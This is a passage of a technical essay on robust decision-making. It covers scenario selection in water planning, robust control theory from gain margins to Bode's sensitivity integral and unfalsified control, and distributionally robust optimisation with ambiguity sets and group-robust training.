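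In theory, maximin and minimax regret depend only on the range of futures, but in practice a sample can miss the worst region. If a plan fails badly in 1% of the space, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 random futures will all miss that region.

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues measured how the choice of futures affects robustness in a standard test problem, in which a town releases pollution into a lake that deteriorates abruptly past a threshold. They tested 4,611 pollution plans on 18,000 futures, grouped into sets of 20 to 100. Some sets were spread evenly, others clustered around four distinct futures, and others ran from the most to the least favourable conditions. Changing the kind of set often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on how the plans ranked. The main exceptions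 were measures of the shape of a plan's results, such as undesirable deviations. The number of futures in a set mattered less than how they were distributed.

This is reassuring for planners who only need a ranking, but all the sets lay within the same limits. The paper also describes an earlier airport-planning experiment that changed the limits. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but worse over a wide range.

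Results from real river basins are less reassuring. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, studied hundreds of water-rights holders in the Upper Colorado basin. They built one set of futures around recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and a broad one that spanned the other three. The choice of set changed which users were most robust and which conditions mattered most. In Tanzania's Rufiji basin, *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found important differences between reservoir designs optimised for different groups of climate scenarios.

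Reis and Shortridge (2020) point out in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes* that analysts who use these methods because they lack probabilities must still choose limits and distributions for the uncertain conditions. To see how the choice of distribution affects the results, Reis and Shortridge ran the whole procedure four times, with a different distribution each time.

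### Finding weaknesses instead of ranking plans

Practitioners reply that the even spread is only a starting point. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, explains that analysts first treat futures as equally likely, then discuss with the people affected which ones are relevant or likely. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, describe the method as a way to bring numbers into debates between people who disagree even about what the problem is.

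This answers part of the objection. "The reservoir fails if rainfall drops below 500 millimetres" is a statement about the model, and it stays true however densely the analyst samples dry years. The council can then ask how likely such years would have to be before another plan became better. In the earlier calculation, the reservoir was best if the probability of severe drought was below about 0.52. Members who disagree about the probability may still all place it on the same side of 0.52. The council still uses probability in its decision, but only at the end, where everyone can see it and dispute it.

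The reply is weaker when the model has many uncertain conditions, because planners then rely on the analysis to identify which weaknesses deserve attention. Quinn and colleagues found that the weaknesses it identifies also change with the set of futures. Reed, who discusses their study, concludes that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems and that analysts should also experiment with how they design the exploration. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Quinn and colleagues advise planners to use several competing sets of futures.

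Using several sets can show that a conclusion depends on one of them, but it can't reveal a hazard that the model leaves out, such as a chemical spill.

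## How does control engineering guarantee stability when the model is wrong?

Control engineers, who design autopilots and thermostats, can sometimes prove that a design works for infinitely many versions of a system without simulating any of them. Water planners, by contrast, test a plan on thousands of futures and hope they have not left out an important one. The control engineers' proof starts from a nominal model, which is their best guess at how the system behaves, and a limit on how wrong that model can be.

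Their basic tool is feedback, in which a controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurement to decide how to act on it. Consider a very simple unstable system, a crude stand-in for a broomstick balanced on a hand. If x is the deviation from upright and u is the correction, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u$$

A loop is stable if deviations die away. Suppose a deviation x follows dx/dt = x + u, where u is the controller's correction. With no correction, any deviation grows faster and faster. If the controller applies u = −kx, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so deviations die away when k is above 1 and grow when it is below 1.

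Now suppose k is 2, but a worn motor delivers m times the intended correction. The equation is then dx/dt = (1 − 2m)x, and the loop is stable as long as m is above one half. The range of m over which a loop stays stable is called its gain margin. In this loop, the correction can fall by almost half or increase by any amount without causing instability.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

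In the early 1970s, control theorists cared more about optimality than about stability margins. Their leading method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, produces the controller with the lowest average penalty. The designer supplies a linear model, a description of the random noise, and a penalty that rises with the square of the deviations and corrections. In *Editorial*, a short history of the field, Safonov and Fan (1997) recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

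Optimal controllers can tolerate fairly large errors in the model when they can measure every variable in it. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, proved that they remain stable if their control signals lose up to 50% of their strength or increase by any amount, even if all the control channels change at once. But engineers can rarely measure everything, so LQG adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from the model and the noisy measurements. In 1978 John Doyle, who worked with Honeywell, gave an example in which adding the filter leaves almost no margin for such changes.

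His system has two variables, and the controller can measure only the first:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost to minimise is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on deviations and less on effort. The optimal controller multiplies the filter's estimate of x₁ + x₂ by −f, and the filter corrects its two estimates by d times the error in its prediction of y, where

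$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

The design assumes that m is exactly 1. To find out what happens at other values, engineers write down the system's characteristic polynomial, whose roots describe how fast deviations grow or shrink. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The last coefficient is 1 − (m − 1)df, so stability requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

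If q and σ are both 1, f and d are about 4.24, and a correction 6% stronger than intended destabilises the loop. If both are 96, f and d are 12, and a correction 0.7% too strong is enough. Larger values make the margin as small as we like. Smaller values hardly increase it, because f and d are never below 4, so an increase of more than 6.25% always destabilises the loop. The loop also becomes unstable if the correction is too weak, by about 8% when q and σ are 1.

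The controller is optimal only for the model in which m is 1. Engineers had often raised q and σ hoping to make a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example doing so makes it more sensitive. Doyle concluded that LQG designs have no guaranteed margins in general, so designers must check the margins of each one.

### One inequality for infinitely many systems

Control engineers addressed this by including the model's error in the design problem. They write the real system as the nominal model multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is the unknown relative error. In Doyle's example Δ is the number m − 1, but it could also represent a slow valve or a vibration that the model leaves out. The designer assumes only that Δ is stable and never amplifies a signal by more than a factor of δ.

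Let z be the signal that enters Δ, and write ‖z‖ for its size. What comes out of Δ has a size of at most δ‖z‖. It then travels round the rest of the loop, which amplifies it by at most a factor γ, and joins whatever signal r arrives from outside. Therefore

$$\|z\| \le \|r\| + \gamma\delta\,\|z\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|z\| \le \frac{\|r\|}{1-\gamma\delta} \quad \text{if } \gamma\delta < 1$$

The small-gain theorem grew out of work by George Zames and I. W. Sandberg in the 1960s. It guarantees stability if γδ, the product of the gains around the loop, is below 1, because a disturbance then shrinks on each trip round the loop and its total effect stays finite. Zames, as quoted by Safonov and Fan, hoped to reach useful conclusions "from only coarse information about a system".

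To apply the theorem, engineers need γ. A linear system responds to a steady oscillation with an oscillation of the same frequency, and it amplifies some frequencies more than others. Its H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency. For the broomstick loop, the amplification at frequency ω is

$$|T(\omega)| = \frac{k}{\sqrt{(k-1)^2+\omega^2}}$$

When k is 2, the largest value is 2 and occurs for signals that hardly change. The theorem guarantees stability for every relative error below 50%. This matches the earlier result that the loop fails when it loses half its strength. The loop would be stable if its strength doubled, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because the bound is the same for increases and decreases. In Doyle's loop, γ is df, which is about 18 when q and σ are 1 and 144 when they are 96, so the test would have exposed the problem.

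In H-infinity design, which Zames introduced in 1981, the engineer looks for the controller that minimises the largest amplification, usually giving more weight to the frequencies where she trusts the model least. Raising k from 2 to 10 in the broomstick loop increases the tolerance for slow errors from 50% to 90%, but reduces the tolerance at a frequency of 10 from about 500% to 135%. Models are usually worst at high frequencies, so the larger k may be the riskier choice.

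Sometimes no controller is good enough. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that if deviations grow at rate p and the controller reacts after a delay τ, the norm is at least e^{pτ}. A person balancing a stick reacts after about 0.3 seconds. For a stick with an effective length of one metre, the norm is therefore at least 2.6, so the test cannot guarantee stability for relative errors above 39%. At 25 centimetres the limit is 15%, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

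The small-gain theorem improves on the town's table because one inequality covers every error within the bound. Nobody has to list the errors, and some may have causes the designer never thought of. An unmodelled vibration, for example, does no harm if its effect is small enough. In that limited sense, the theorem protects against unawareness. But someone still has to supply δ. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, separates the mathematical question of how close a system is to instability from the question of whether the tolerated errors include those that can reasonably be expected. Answering the second question takes knowledge of the physical system. A model is usually reliable only for a certain range of inputs, but modellers rarely write the range down, and Lehtomaki notes that no law requires them to.

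Stability is also only part of what people want. Lehtomaki points out that if a system is stable on its own, the most robust choice is no feedback, which may leave it too slow or too exposed to disturbances.

### Using knowledge of where errors enter

The small-gain test can be far too cautious when a system has several separate sources of error. Suppose a chemical plant has two valves, each with its own unknown error. The matrix M describes how the rest of the plant carries signals between the places where the errors enter:

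$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A disturbance at the second valve grows tenfold by the time it reaches the first, but a disturbance at the first never reaches the second. A disturbance at either valve also returns to that same valve at half its size. M can amplify disturbances by a factor of at most about 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for model errors of up to about 0.1.

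If each error stays at its own valve, this is needlessly strict. The amplified signal arrives at the first valve and cannot return to the second, so it cannot build up. Only the two small loops of strength 0.5 matter, so each valve can have an error of almost 2 before its loop becomes unstable. Knowing where the errors enter increases the tolerance about twentyfold.

Doyle's structured singular value, which he introduced in 1982 and named μ, turns this into a general measure. For a given structure of errors,

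$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\text{size of } \Delta : \Delta \text{ has the structure and } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}$$

The determinant is zero when a signal can sustain itself in the loop, so μ is one divided by the size of the smallest error that allows this. In the example μ is 0.5. Engineers calculate M at each frequency and check that μ times the error bound stays below 1. According to Safonov and Fan, a fairly simple calculation gives the exact value of μ when there are three or fewer separate errors that can each change both the strength and the timing of a signal.

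The extra tolerance depends on the assumed structure being right. Suppose a leaking pipe lets the first valve affect the second. A link of strength 0.1 is enough to destabilise the plant, even if both valves work perfectly, because it closes the loop that contains the factor of 10. An engineer who relied on μ would have thought the plant could tolerate errors twenty times as large.

Parrilo (2019), in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, dates robust control to the 1980s and its counterpart in economics to the 2000s.

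### What feedback cannot remove

Even with a perfect model, feedback has a cost. The sensitivity S(ω) compares a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without. A value below 1 means that feedback reduces disturbances at that frequency, and a value above 1 means that it makes them worse. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a constraint on S that engineers later extended to unstable systems:

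$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The sum adds up the growth rates of the deviations that would grow without control, so it is zero if the system is stable on its own. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas must cancel for a stable system, and the harmful area must be larger for an unstable one. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

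Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) state in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* that Bode's theorem requires the system to be linear and unchanging over time, and the loop's response to fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. The broomstick loop does not meet this last condition. If k is 4, S is below 1 at every frequency, so the feedback appears to have no downside, but only because the model assumes that the motor reacts instantly. With a realistic lag in the motor, the condition holds and the integral equals π.

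Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains why engineers cannot reduce the theorem's effect by spreading the harm thinly over very high frequencies. The controller would have to shape the response precisely at frequencies where nobody knows how the hardware behaves. All the benefits and nearly all the harm therefore have to fit within what Stein calls the available bandwidth.

His main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, deviations in its pitch grew at a rate of 6 per second, and the flexing of its body and the speed of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. The designers wanted good performance up to about 3. If S rises steadily up to that frequency and is then constant up to 40, Bode's integral gives the constant level as

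$$\exp\left(\frac{6\pi + 3}{40}\right) \approx 1.7$$

Over most of the usable range, the controller therefore had to amplify disturbances by about 70%. A high value of S also means the loop is close to instability. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but the best design of this shape reached only 35. Several teams looked for a better controller before agreeing that the limit was unavoidable, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

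Stein also warns that a controller can stabilise an unstable system only locally. In the broomstick example, if the correction cannot exceed 1 in either direction, no controller can bring the deviation back once it passes 1. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing in 1989, and press reports attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. A linear stability guarantee does not cover such cases unless the engineer accounts for the hardware's limits.

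### Forests planted for the expected fires

The waterbed effect resembles a broader idea that Doyle developed with the physicist Jean Carlson. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this idea with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A spark lands on a site and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The planner knows where sparks are likely and leaves some sites empty as firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best designs have small patches of trees where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. They keep more than 90% of the sites as living trees, far more than random planting can achieve. But if the sparks fall elsewhere, or a single tree grows in a firebreak, the losses can be much larger.

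Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of this model exactly. In two dimensions, the best size for a patch is proportional to p^{−2/3}, where p is the local chance of a spark. Suppose sparks are eight times as likely in the northern half of a forest as in the southern half. The southern patches should then be four times as large. If a northern patch has an area of 1, and we compare the design with an evenly divided forest that has the same total length of firebreaks, the average areas burnt are:

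| Design | Sparks mostly in the north, as expected | Sparks mostly in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the north | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Evenly divided | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Tuning the design reduces the average loss by a quarter if the forecast is right, and roughly doubles it if the pattern reverses.

This calculation holds for the model forest, but no counterpart to Bode's integral forces every gain to be offset by a loss elsewhere. A badly planned forest can lose more under both patterns. A planner may also make the forest much safer with little loss of yield. Newman and colleagues found that designing with a strong aversion to large fires reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888, while ruling out fires that destroy the whole forest. They conjectured that such designs would also cope better with a change in the sparks.

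Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in power grids, computer networks and living cells, which withstand common disturbances but can fail badly after a small, unusual one. They are arguing by analogy, since their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Later work comes somewhat closer to real networks. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give analytical and numerical evidence that large networks with linear dynamics cannot be both highly robust to changes in their connections and highly efficient at responding to signals. Power grids and cells are not linear, so the result supports the analogy without proving it.

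### Letting data reject controllers

If the error bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. Engineers could use an adaptive controller, which learns about the system while running it, but most adaptive methods also start from assumptions about the system. Safonov (2016), in *Robust control*, warns that if those assumptions are false, an adaptive algorithm can keep preferring a destabilising controller even when the instability is obvious to any casual observer.

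His alternative is unfalsified control, which *The unfalsified control concept* (Safonov and Tsao, 1995) describes as a direct path from experiment to controller. The engineer starts with a set of candidate controllers and a performance standard. The algorithm needs no model of the system; it records the corrections u and the measurements y, and rejects any candidate that the record shows would have failed the standard.

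It can judge a controller that is not running because of a simple trick. Suppose each candidate applies a correction of C times the gap between a target r and the measurement, so that u = C(r − y). For any recorded u and y, the algorithm can work out the target that would have led this candidate to produce exactly the same record:

$$\tilde r = \frac{u}{C} + y$$

The next step is to measure how well the candidate would have followed that imaginary target. A common score, where lower is better, is the sum of the energy of the corrections and the energy of the tracking error, divided by the energy of the target.

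*Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues) proves that a method of this kind eventually stabilises the system, even if the system is nonlinear and however complex it is. The proof assumes that at least one candidate can stabilise the system, that the score can detect instability, and that the algorithm can reconstruct each candidate's imaginary target in a stable way.

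The method can take a long time to settle on a controller that works. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, tested it on the same unstable system as the broomstick example, with two candidates, C = 2 and C = 0.5. Only C = 2 stabilises the system. They began with that controller and a target that followed a sine wave, and after five seconds the algorithm switched to C = 0.5. It did so because it prefers lower scores, and over a long record from the working loop, C = 2 scores 5 while C = 0.5 scores 2. Each score is divided by the target that the controller would have needed to produce the recorded corrections, and C = 0.5 would have needed a much larger target. Its failure becomes visible only after it takes over and the deviations grow.

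In one run with a larger initial deviation, the bad controller stayed in use for 20 seconds and the correction signal rose above 7,000. Dehghani and colleagues found no general limit on how long this can last. The theorem is still correct, since the algorithm did return to the good controller, but an aircraft would not survive that long a delay. Jin, Chang and Safonov later reduced the problem with a score that gives less weight to old data, which also helps when the system changes slowly or infrequently.

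Safonov calls the concept "assumption-free", and it does avoid assumptions about the structure of the system. But the engineer must still choose the candidates in advance, and the system must survive while the algorithm tries them. If an aircraft's wing is damaged so that none of the candidates can stabilise it, the data will count against all of them, but the algorithm will have no others to try.

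## What does distributionally robust optimisation protect against?

The small-gain theorem covers every error up to a certain size in a model of a system. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to probabilities. The planner starts from a best-guess distribution over the situations, usually the frequencies in a record, and allows for every distribution that is close enough to it. These distributions form the ambiguity set 𝒫. The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set:

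$$\max_f \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f,s)$$

The size of 𝒫 determines how cautious the rule is. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the rule maximises expected payoff. If 𝒫 contains every distribution over the situation set, the worst one for a plan puts all its probability on that plan's worst situation, so the rule becomes maximin.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a problem that arises even when the record is representative. Suppose a council scores many plans on a short record. The plan with the highest score is probably one that the record happened to favour, so it will tend to do worse in future than its score suggests. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Scoring each plan under the worst nearby distribution lowers the scores of the plans that depend most on chance features of the record.

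### Three kinds of ambiguity set

The oldest kind fixes a few averages, which statisticians call moments. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when she knows only the mean and variance of demand. For a quantity Z, such as annual rainfall, the set is

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : \mathbb{E}_P[Z] = \mu,\; \mathbb{E}_P[(Z-\mu)^2] = \sigma^2\}$$

Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. If annual rainfall averages 600 millimetres with a standard deviation of 100, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a year at least 300 millimetres from the average to one in nine. If rainfall were normally distributed, the chance would be about 0.3%. Among distributions with this mean and standard deviation, the worst case reaches one in nine and has only three possible values, 300, 600 and 900 millimetres. Collecting more data doesn't remove this difference,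 because even knowing the mean and variance exactly doesn't determine the rest of the distribution.

The second kind is a divergence ball, which contains the distributions within a certain divergence of a reference distribution P̂. The most familiar divergence is Kullback and Leibler's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) = \sum_s P(s)\,\ln\frac{P(s)}{\hat P(s)} \le r$$

Suppose the town gives each of its three kinds of year a starting probability of one third and sets the radius r to 0.1. The worst distribution for the reservoir then raises the probability of severe drought to about 55%. Worst-case expected payoffs are 51.1 for the reservoir, 56.7 for desalination and 54.1 for the mixed plan. The rule selects the reservoir if r is below about 0.04 and desalination if r is higher. Once r reaches about 1.1, the ball contains every distribution over the three kinds of year.

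The third kind is a Wasserstein ball. Kuhn and colleagues explain it by picturing each distribution as a pile of sand. Turning one pile into the other means moving sand, and the cost of a move is the amount of sand times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost:

$$W(P,\hat P) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t)\, d(s,t)$$

Here π(s,t) is the probability moved from situation t to situation s, and d(s,t) is the distance between them, often called the ground distance. The ball contains every distribution within r of the reference.

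### Events missing from the record

These sets differ in how they treat a situation that is on the planner's list but has never happened. Suppose the town adds the column for a long power failure, in which desalination's payoff is only 5, but the record contains no such year. The reference distribution then gives a long power failure probability zero. Any distribution that gives it a positive probability has an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference, because the formula divides by zero. So every distribution in the ball gives it probability zero, however large the radius.

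Pearson's chi-squared divergence has the same limitation, but some other measures do not. Swapping P and P̂ in the Kullback-Leibler formula gives a ball that can include new situations, and at a radius of 0.05 it allows a power failure a probability of up to 4.9%. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event, allows 5% at the same radius. But according to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers often restrict such balls to situations the reference distribution already includes. This keeps the calculation finite when the reference is a finite record.

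A planner can also give the power failure a small starting probability by hand. If she sets it at 0.1%, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 includes distributions that give the failure a probability of up to about 3.7%. The ball includes these distributions only because she already thought the failure possible and chose a number for it.

Moment sets can allow for an event missing from the record if the planner knows an average from another source. If she knows that the town loses power for two days a year on average, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a year with 40 or more such days to 2/40, or 5%. If she instead estimates the average from a record with no power failures, she gets an average of zero, which makes the limit zero too.

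A Wasserstein ball can include distributions in which the power failure has positive probability, and the ground distance limits how large that probability can be. Suppose the three listed kinds of year are at distance 1 from one another and a power failure is at distance 2 from each. With a radius of 0.1, the probability of a power failure can be at most 0.1/2, or 5%. The worst distribution for desalination moves this 5% from normal years, where the payoff is 60, to the power failure, where it is 55 points lower. This reduces the expected payoff from 57.7 to about 54.9.

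Nobody can read the number 2 off the record. The table shows how much it matters when the radius is 0.2.

| Plan | Starting weights only | Power failure not listed | Power failure at distance 2 | Power failure at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 66.7 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Desalination | 57.7 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| Mixed | 61.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

The last three columns give worst-case expected payoffs. The rule selects the mixed plan if a power failure is at distance 2 and desalination if it is at distance 10. The choice changes at a distance of about 2.8, and the town has no obvious way to decide whether the distance should be above or below that figure.

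The ground distance is easier to justify for measured quantities. A year with 310 millimetres of rain is close to one with 320, even if neither is on record, so a Wasserstein ball covers rainfall values that nobody has listed, much as the small-gain theorem covers errors whose causes nobody has identified. But the distance between a dry year and a power failure has no natural unit. And none of these sets covers a chemical spill that nobody has thought of, because they contain only distributions over a set of situations that the planner fixed in advance.

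### Solving a problem with infinitely many distributions

A computer cannot try every distribution in a ball one by one. The standard solution is duality, which replaces the limit on total movement with a price. For a Wasserstein ball around recorded situations tⱼ with weights p̂ⱼ, the worst-case expected payoff of a plan is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\sum_j \hat p_j \min_s \big[u(s) + \lambda\, d(s,t_j)\big] - \lambda r\Big\}$$

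We can imagine an adversary who moves probability to wherever it does the most damage, with a penalty of λ for each unit of distance. Because this penalty replaces a limit shared across all recorded situations, the adversary can decide about each situation separately. The original problem, which involves infinitely many unknown distributions, then becomes a search for the single number λ, plus one smaller problem for each recorded situation.

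In the example with a radius of 0.1, the right price is 27.5. Moving a normal year to a power failure then carries a penalty of 55 and reduces the payoff by 55, so the adversary is indifferent. Moving any other year would reduce the payoff by less than the penalty. The bracketed minimum is therefore 60, 58 and 55 for the three kinds of year, with an average of 57.7. Subtracting 27.5 × 0.1 gives 54.9, as before. Kuhn and colleagues report that for N recorded situations, a worst distribution, if one exists, needs at most N + 1 situations. Here it uses all four, because only part of the probability of a normal year moves.

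*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) gives a short proof of this formula for references with unequal weights. The smaller problems are easy if there are only a few possible situations, or if the payoff has a convenient shape, such as a combination of straight lines. But fixing moments higher than the variance, for example, generally leads to problems with no known efficient method.

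### An average plus a penalty

For some problems the answer is even simpler. Suppose a water shortage costs the town 2 points for every unit by which demand exceeds capacity, and demand has no upper limit. Guo's version of a known formula for losses made of straight lines is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \sum_j \hat p_j\, \ell(z_j) + rL$$

Here ℓ is the loss, zⱼ are the recorded values, and L is the steepest slope of the loss. With a radius of 10 units, the worst-case average loss is 20 points higher than the recorded average.

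To see why, suppose recorded demand has always been 30 units below capacity. Moving 1% of the probability up by 1,000 units uses the whole budget and adds 19.4 points to the average cost. Moving 0.1% up by 10,000 units uses the same budget and adds 19.94. The worst case is an extremely rare and enormous demand, and in the limit the added cost for a given budget depends only on the slope of the loss. For other losses whose slope is limited, the formula gives an upper bound.

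The formula also shows that this kind of robustness can have no effect on the decision. Building more capacity changes when a shortage begins but not the cost of each extra unit of unmet demand, so the penalty is 20 points at every capacity. The council would therefore build the same capacity as it would using the record alone. A realistic upper limit on demand would make the penalty depend on capacity.

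In machine learning the penalty usually does change the result. Many models predict an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements, and large weights make the loss steep, so the penalty favours small weights. Statisticians had long added such penalties, a practice called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Kuhn and colleagues describe several results in which adding the penalty is exactly equivalent to optimising for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, including one for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. So regularisation, already in common use, provided part of what distributional robustness offers.

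### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the chosen plan's true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss the planner calculated.

The required radius can be large. In the standard bound that Guo sets out, the radius for a large sample of N observations in m dimensions shrinks in proportion to

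$$N^{-1/\max\{m,2\}}$$

Halving the radius takes four times as much data when there are one or two measured quantities, and about a thousand times as much when there are ten. The bound also contains constants that depend on how often the true distribution produces extreme values, which the planner doesn't know.

A planner with a single decision to make can often use a smaller ball, because she needs a reliable estimate of one plan's cost, not of the whole distribution. In the results that Kuhn and colleagues survey, the effect of robustness soon becomes smaller than ordinary sampling error if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N as N grows, and outweighs it if the radius shrinks more slowly.

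The planner can also use the data to choose the radius. In cross-validation, she sets aside part of the record, tries several radii on the rest, and keeps the one that leads to the best decisions on the part she set aside. Guo instead trains one model to predict the distribution and another to predict the radius. He then calibrates the radius so that it would have been large enough in a required share of past cases that neither model has used. In tests on stock ordering and investment portfolios, calibration could make the sets more reliable, but it did not consistently produce smaller radii or better decisions. A set that contains the true distribution as often as required can still lead to a poor decision.

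The calibration assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable, much as Zabell assumed that the order of observations carries no information. Guo warns that randomly splitting a financial record, where order matters, would invalidate the guarantee.

The planner can also set the radius by judgement, using what she knows about the flaws in her data. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, match the type of ball to the flaw. If measurements contain errors of limited size, they suggest a version of the Wasserstein ball in which no observation can move further than that limit. If some records are simply wrong, the radius of a total variation ball can be the share of bad records. If the data come from a different population, the radius of a Wasserstein ball should reflect how different that population is.

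### Sampling error and a changed world

The statistical guarantees assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the future comes from the same one. They protect the town against having too few years of data. As the record grows, the usual radii shrink towards zero and the rule approaches ordinary maximisation of expected payoff. This is sensible if the climate is stable, but if it is changing, a long record from the old climate gives the town a very small ball around the wrong distribution.

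A larger radius can cover the change, but only if someone can limit its size. Let P be the old distribution, P′ the new one and P̂ the record. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

$$W(P',\hat P) \le W(P',P) + W(P,\hat P) \le \gamma + \varepsilon$$

The planner can estimate ε, the allowance for sampling error, from the amount of data and some assumptions about extremes. But γ, the allowance for change, has to come from elsewhere. Suppose the new climate makes a severe drought 60% likely and the other two kinds of year 20% each. If any two kinds of year are a distance of 1 apart, the new weights are about 0.27 from the old equal weights, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the old weights would miss them. A climate model might have supplied that distance, but a record that ends before the change could not.

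Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, include this requirement in their problem statement, where a known limit on how far future conditions can differ from past ones is an input. They use a sample of a model's past error scores to calculate a threshold that its future scores will rarely exceed if the change stays within that limit. They also compare distributionally robust optimisation with conformal prediction, the family of methods that Guo uses to calibrate his radius. When conditions do not change, conformal prediction needs only interchangeable data, while the robust method needs a ball that contains the true distribution, but both methods need a known limit on the change when conditions may change.

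### The cost of a larger set

A planner who is unsure about γ might choose a very large ball. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which overly cautious sets reduced performance enough to offset the benefit of protection. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) traces part of the problem to the shape of Wasserstein balls. A ball has one budget for the whole situation set, so the adversary can use all of it in one region. A distribution that is very unlikely to have produced the data may then determine the decision. The paper divides the situation set into regions with separate budgets, and in its simulations this can lead to better decisions than an ordinary ball.

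Wang and colleagues make distributionally robust optimisation less cautious by using knowledge of what stays the same. In their example, a government uses a survey to decide who should get a limited resource. Young people were more likely than others to answer the survey, but the relation between people's characteristics and their outcomes is the same for everyone. One way to predict outcomes is to look at similar people in the survey, which works well where there are many of them. Another is to fit a simple formula, which works better for people unlike those surveyed but may have the wrong form. Wang and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around each prediction and allow only distributions that lie in both balls.

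Şen and colleagues extend this idea to any number of sources. A small hospital, for instance, could combine its few patient records with those of a large medical centre whose patients are somewhat different. The exact calculation grows very quickly, and with Wasserstein balls around five sources of 100 records each, known exact methods must consider 10 billion combinations. Şen and colleagues use an approximation that stayed close to the exact answer where they could compute both. In one experiment, they trained a classifier from noisy summary statistics. Combining the sets roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with using one set alone.

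Intersections are less cautious because the planner claims to know more. If each of two balls has a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, the chance that both do could be as low as 90%. If one ball rests on a wrong assumption, such as that a relation has stayed the same when it has changed, the intersection can exclude the true distribution even though the other ball contains it.

### Training for the worst group

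In machine learning, the ambiguity set can consist of groups in the data. An ordinary model minimises its average loss over all training examples, so it may do badly on a small group. Group distributionally robust training, which Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang introduced in 2020, minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta, Z) \mid \text{group } g]$$

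Suppose 90% of the X-rays in a dataset come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B. One classifier errs on 2% of A's images and 20% of B's, an average of 3.8%. Another errs on 4% and 6%, an average of 4.2%. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it would select the first classifier, while group training minimises the highest error in any group, so it would select the second. The second classifier's error rate also stays at or below 6% for any future mixture of the two hospitals' patients, because its error on a mixture is a weighted average of 4% and 6%.

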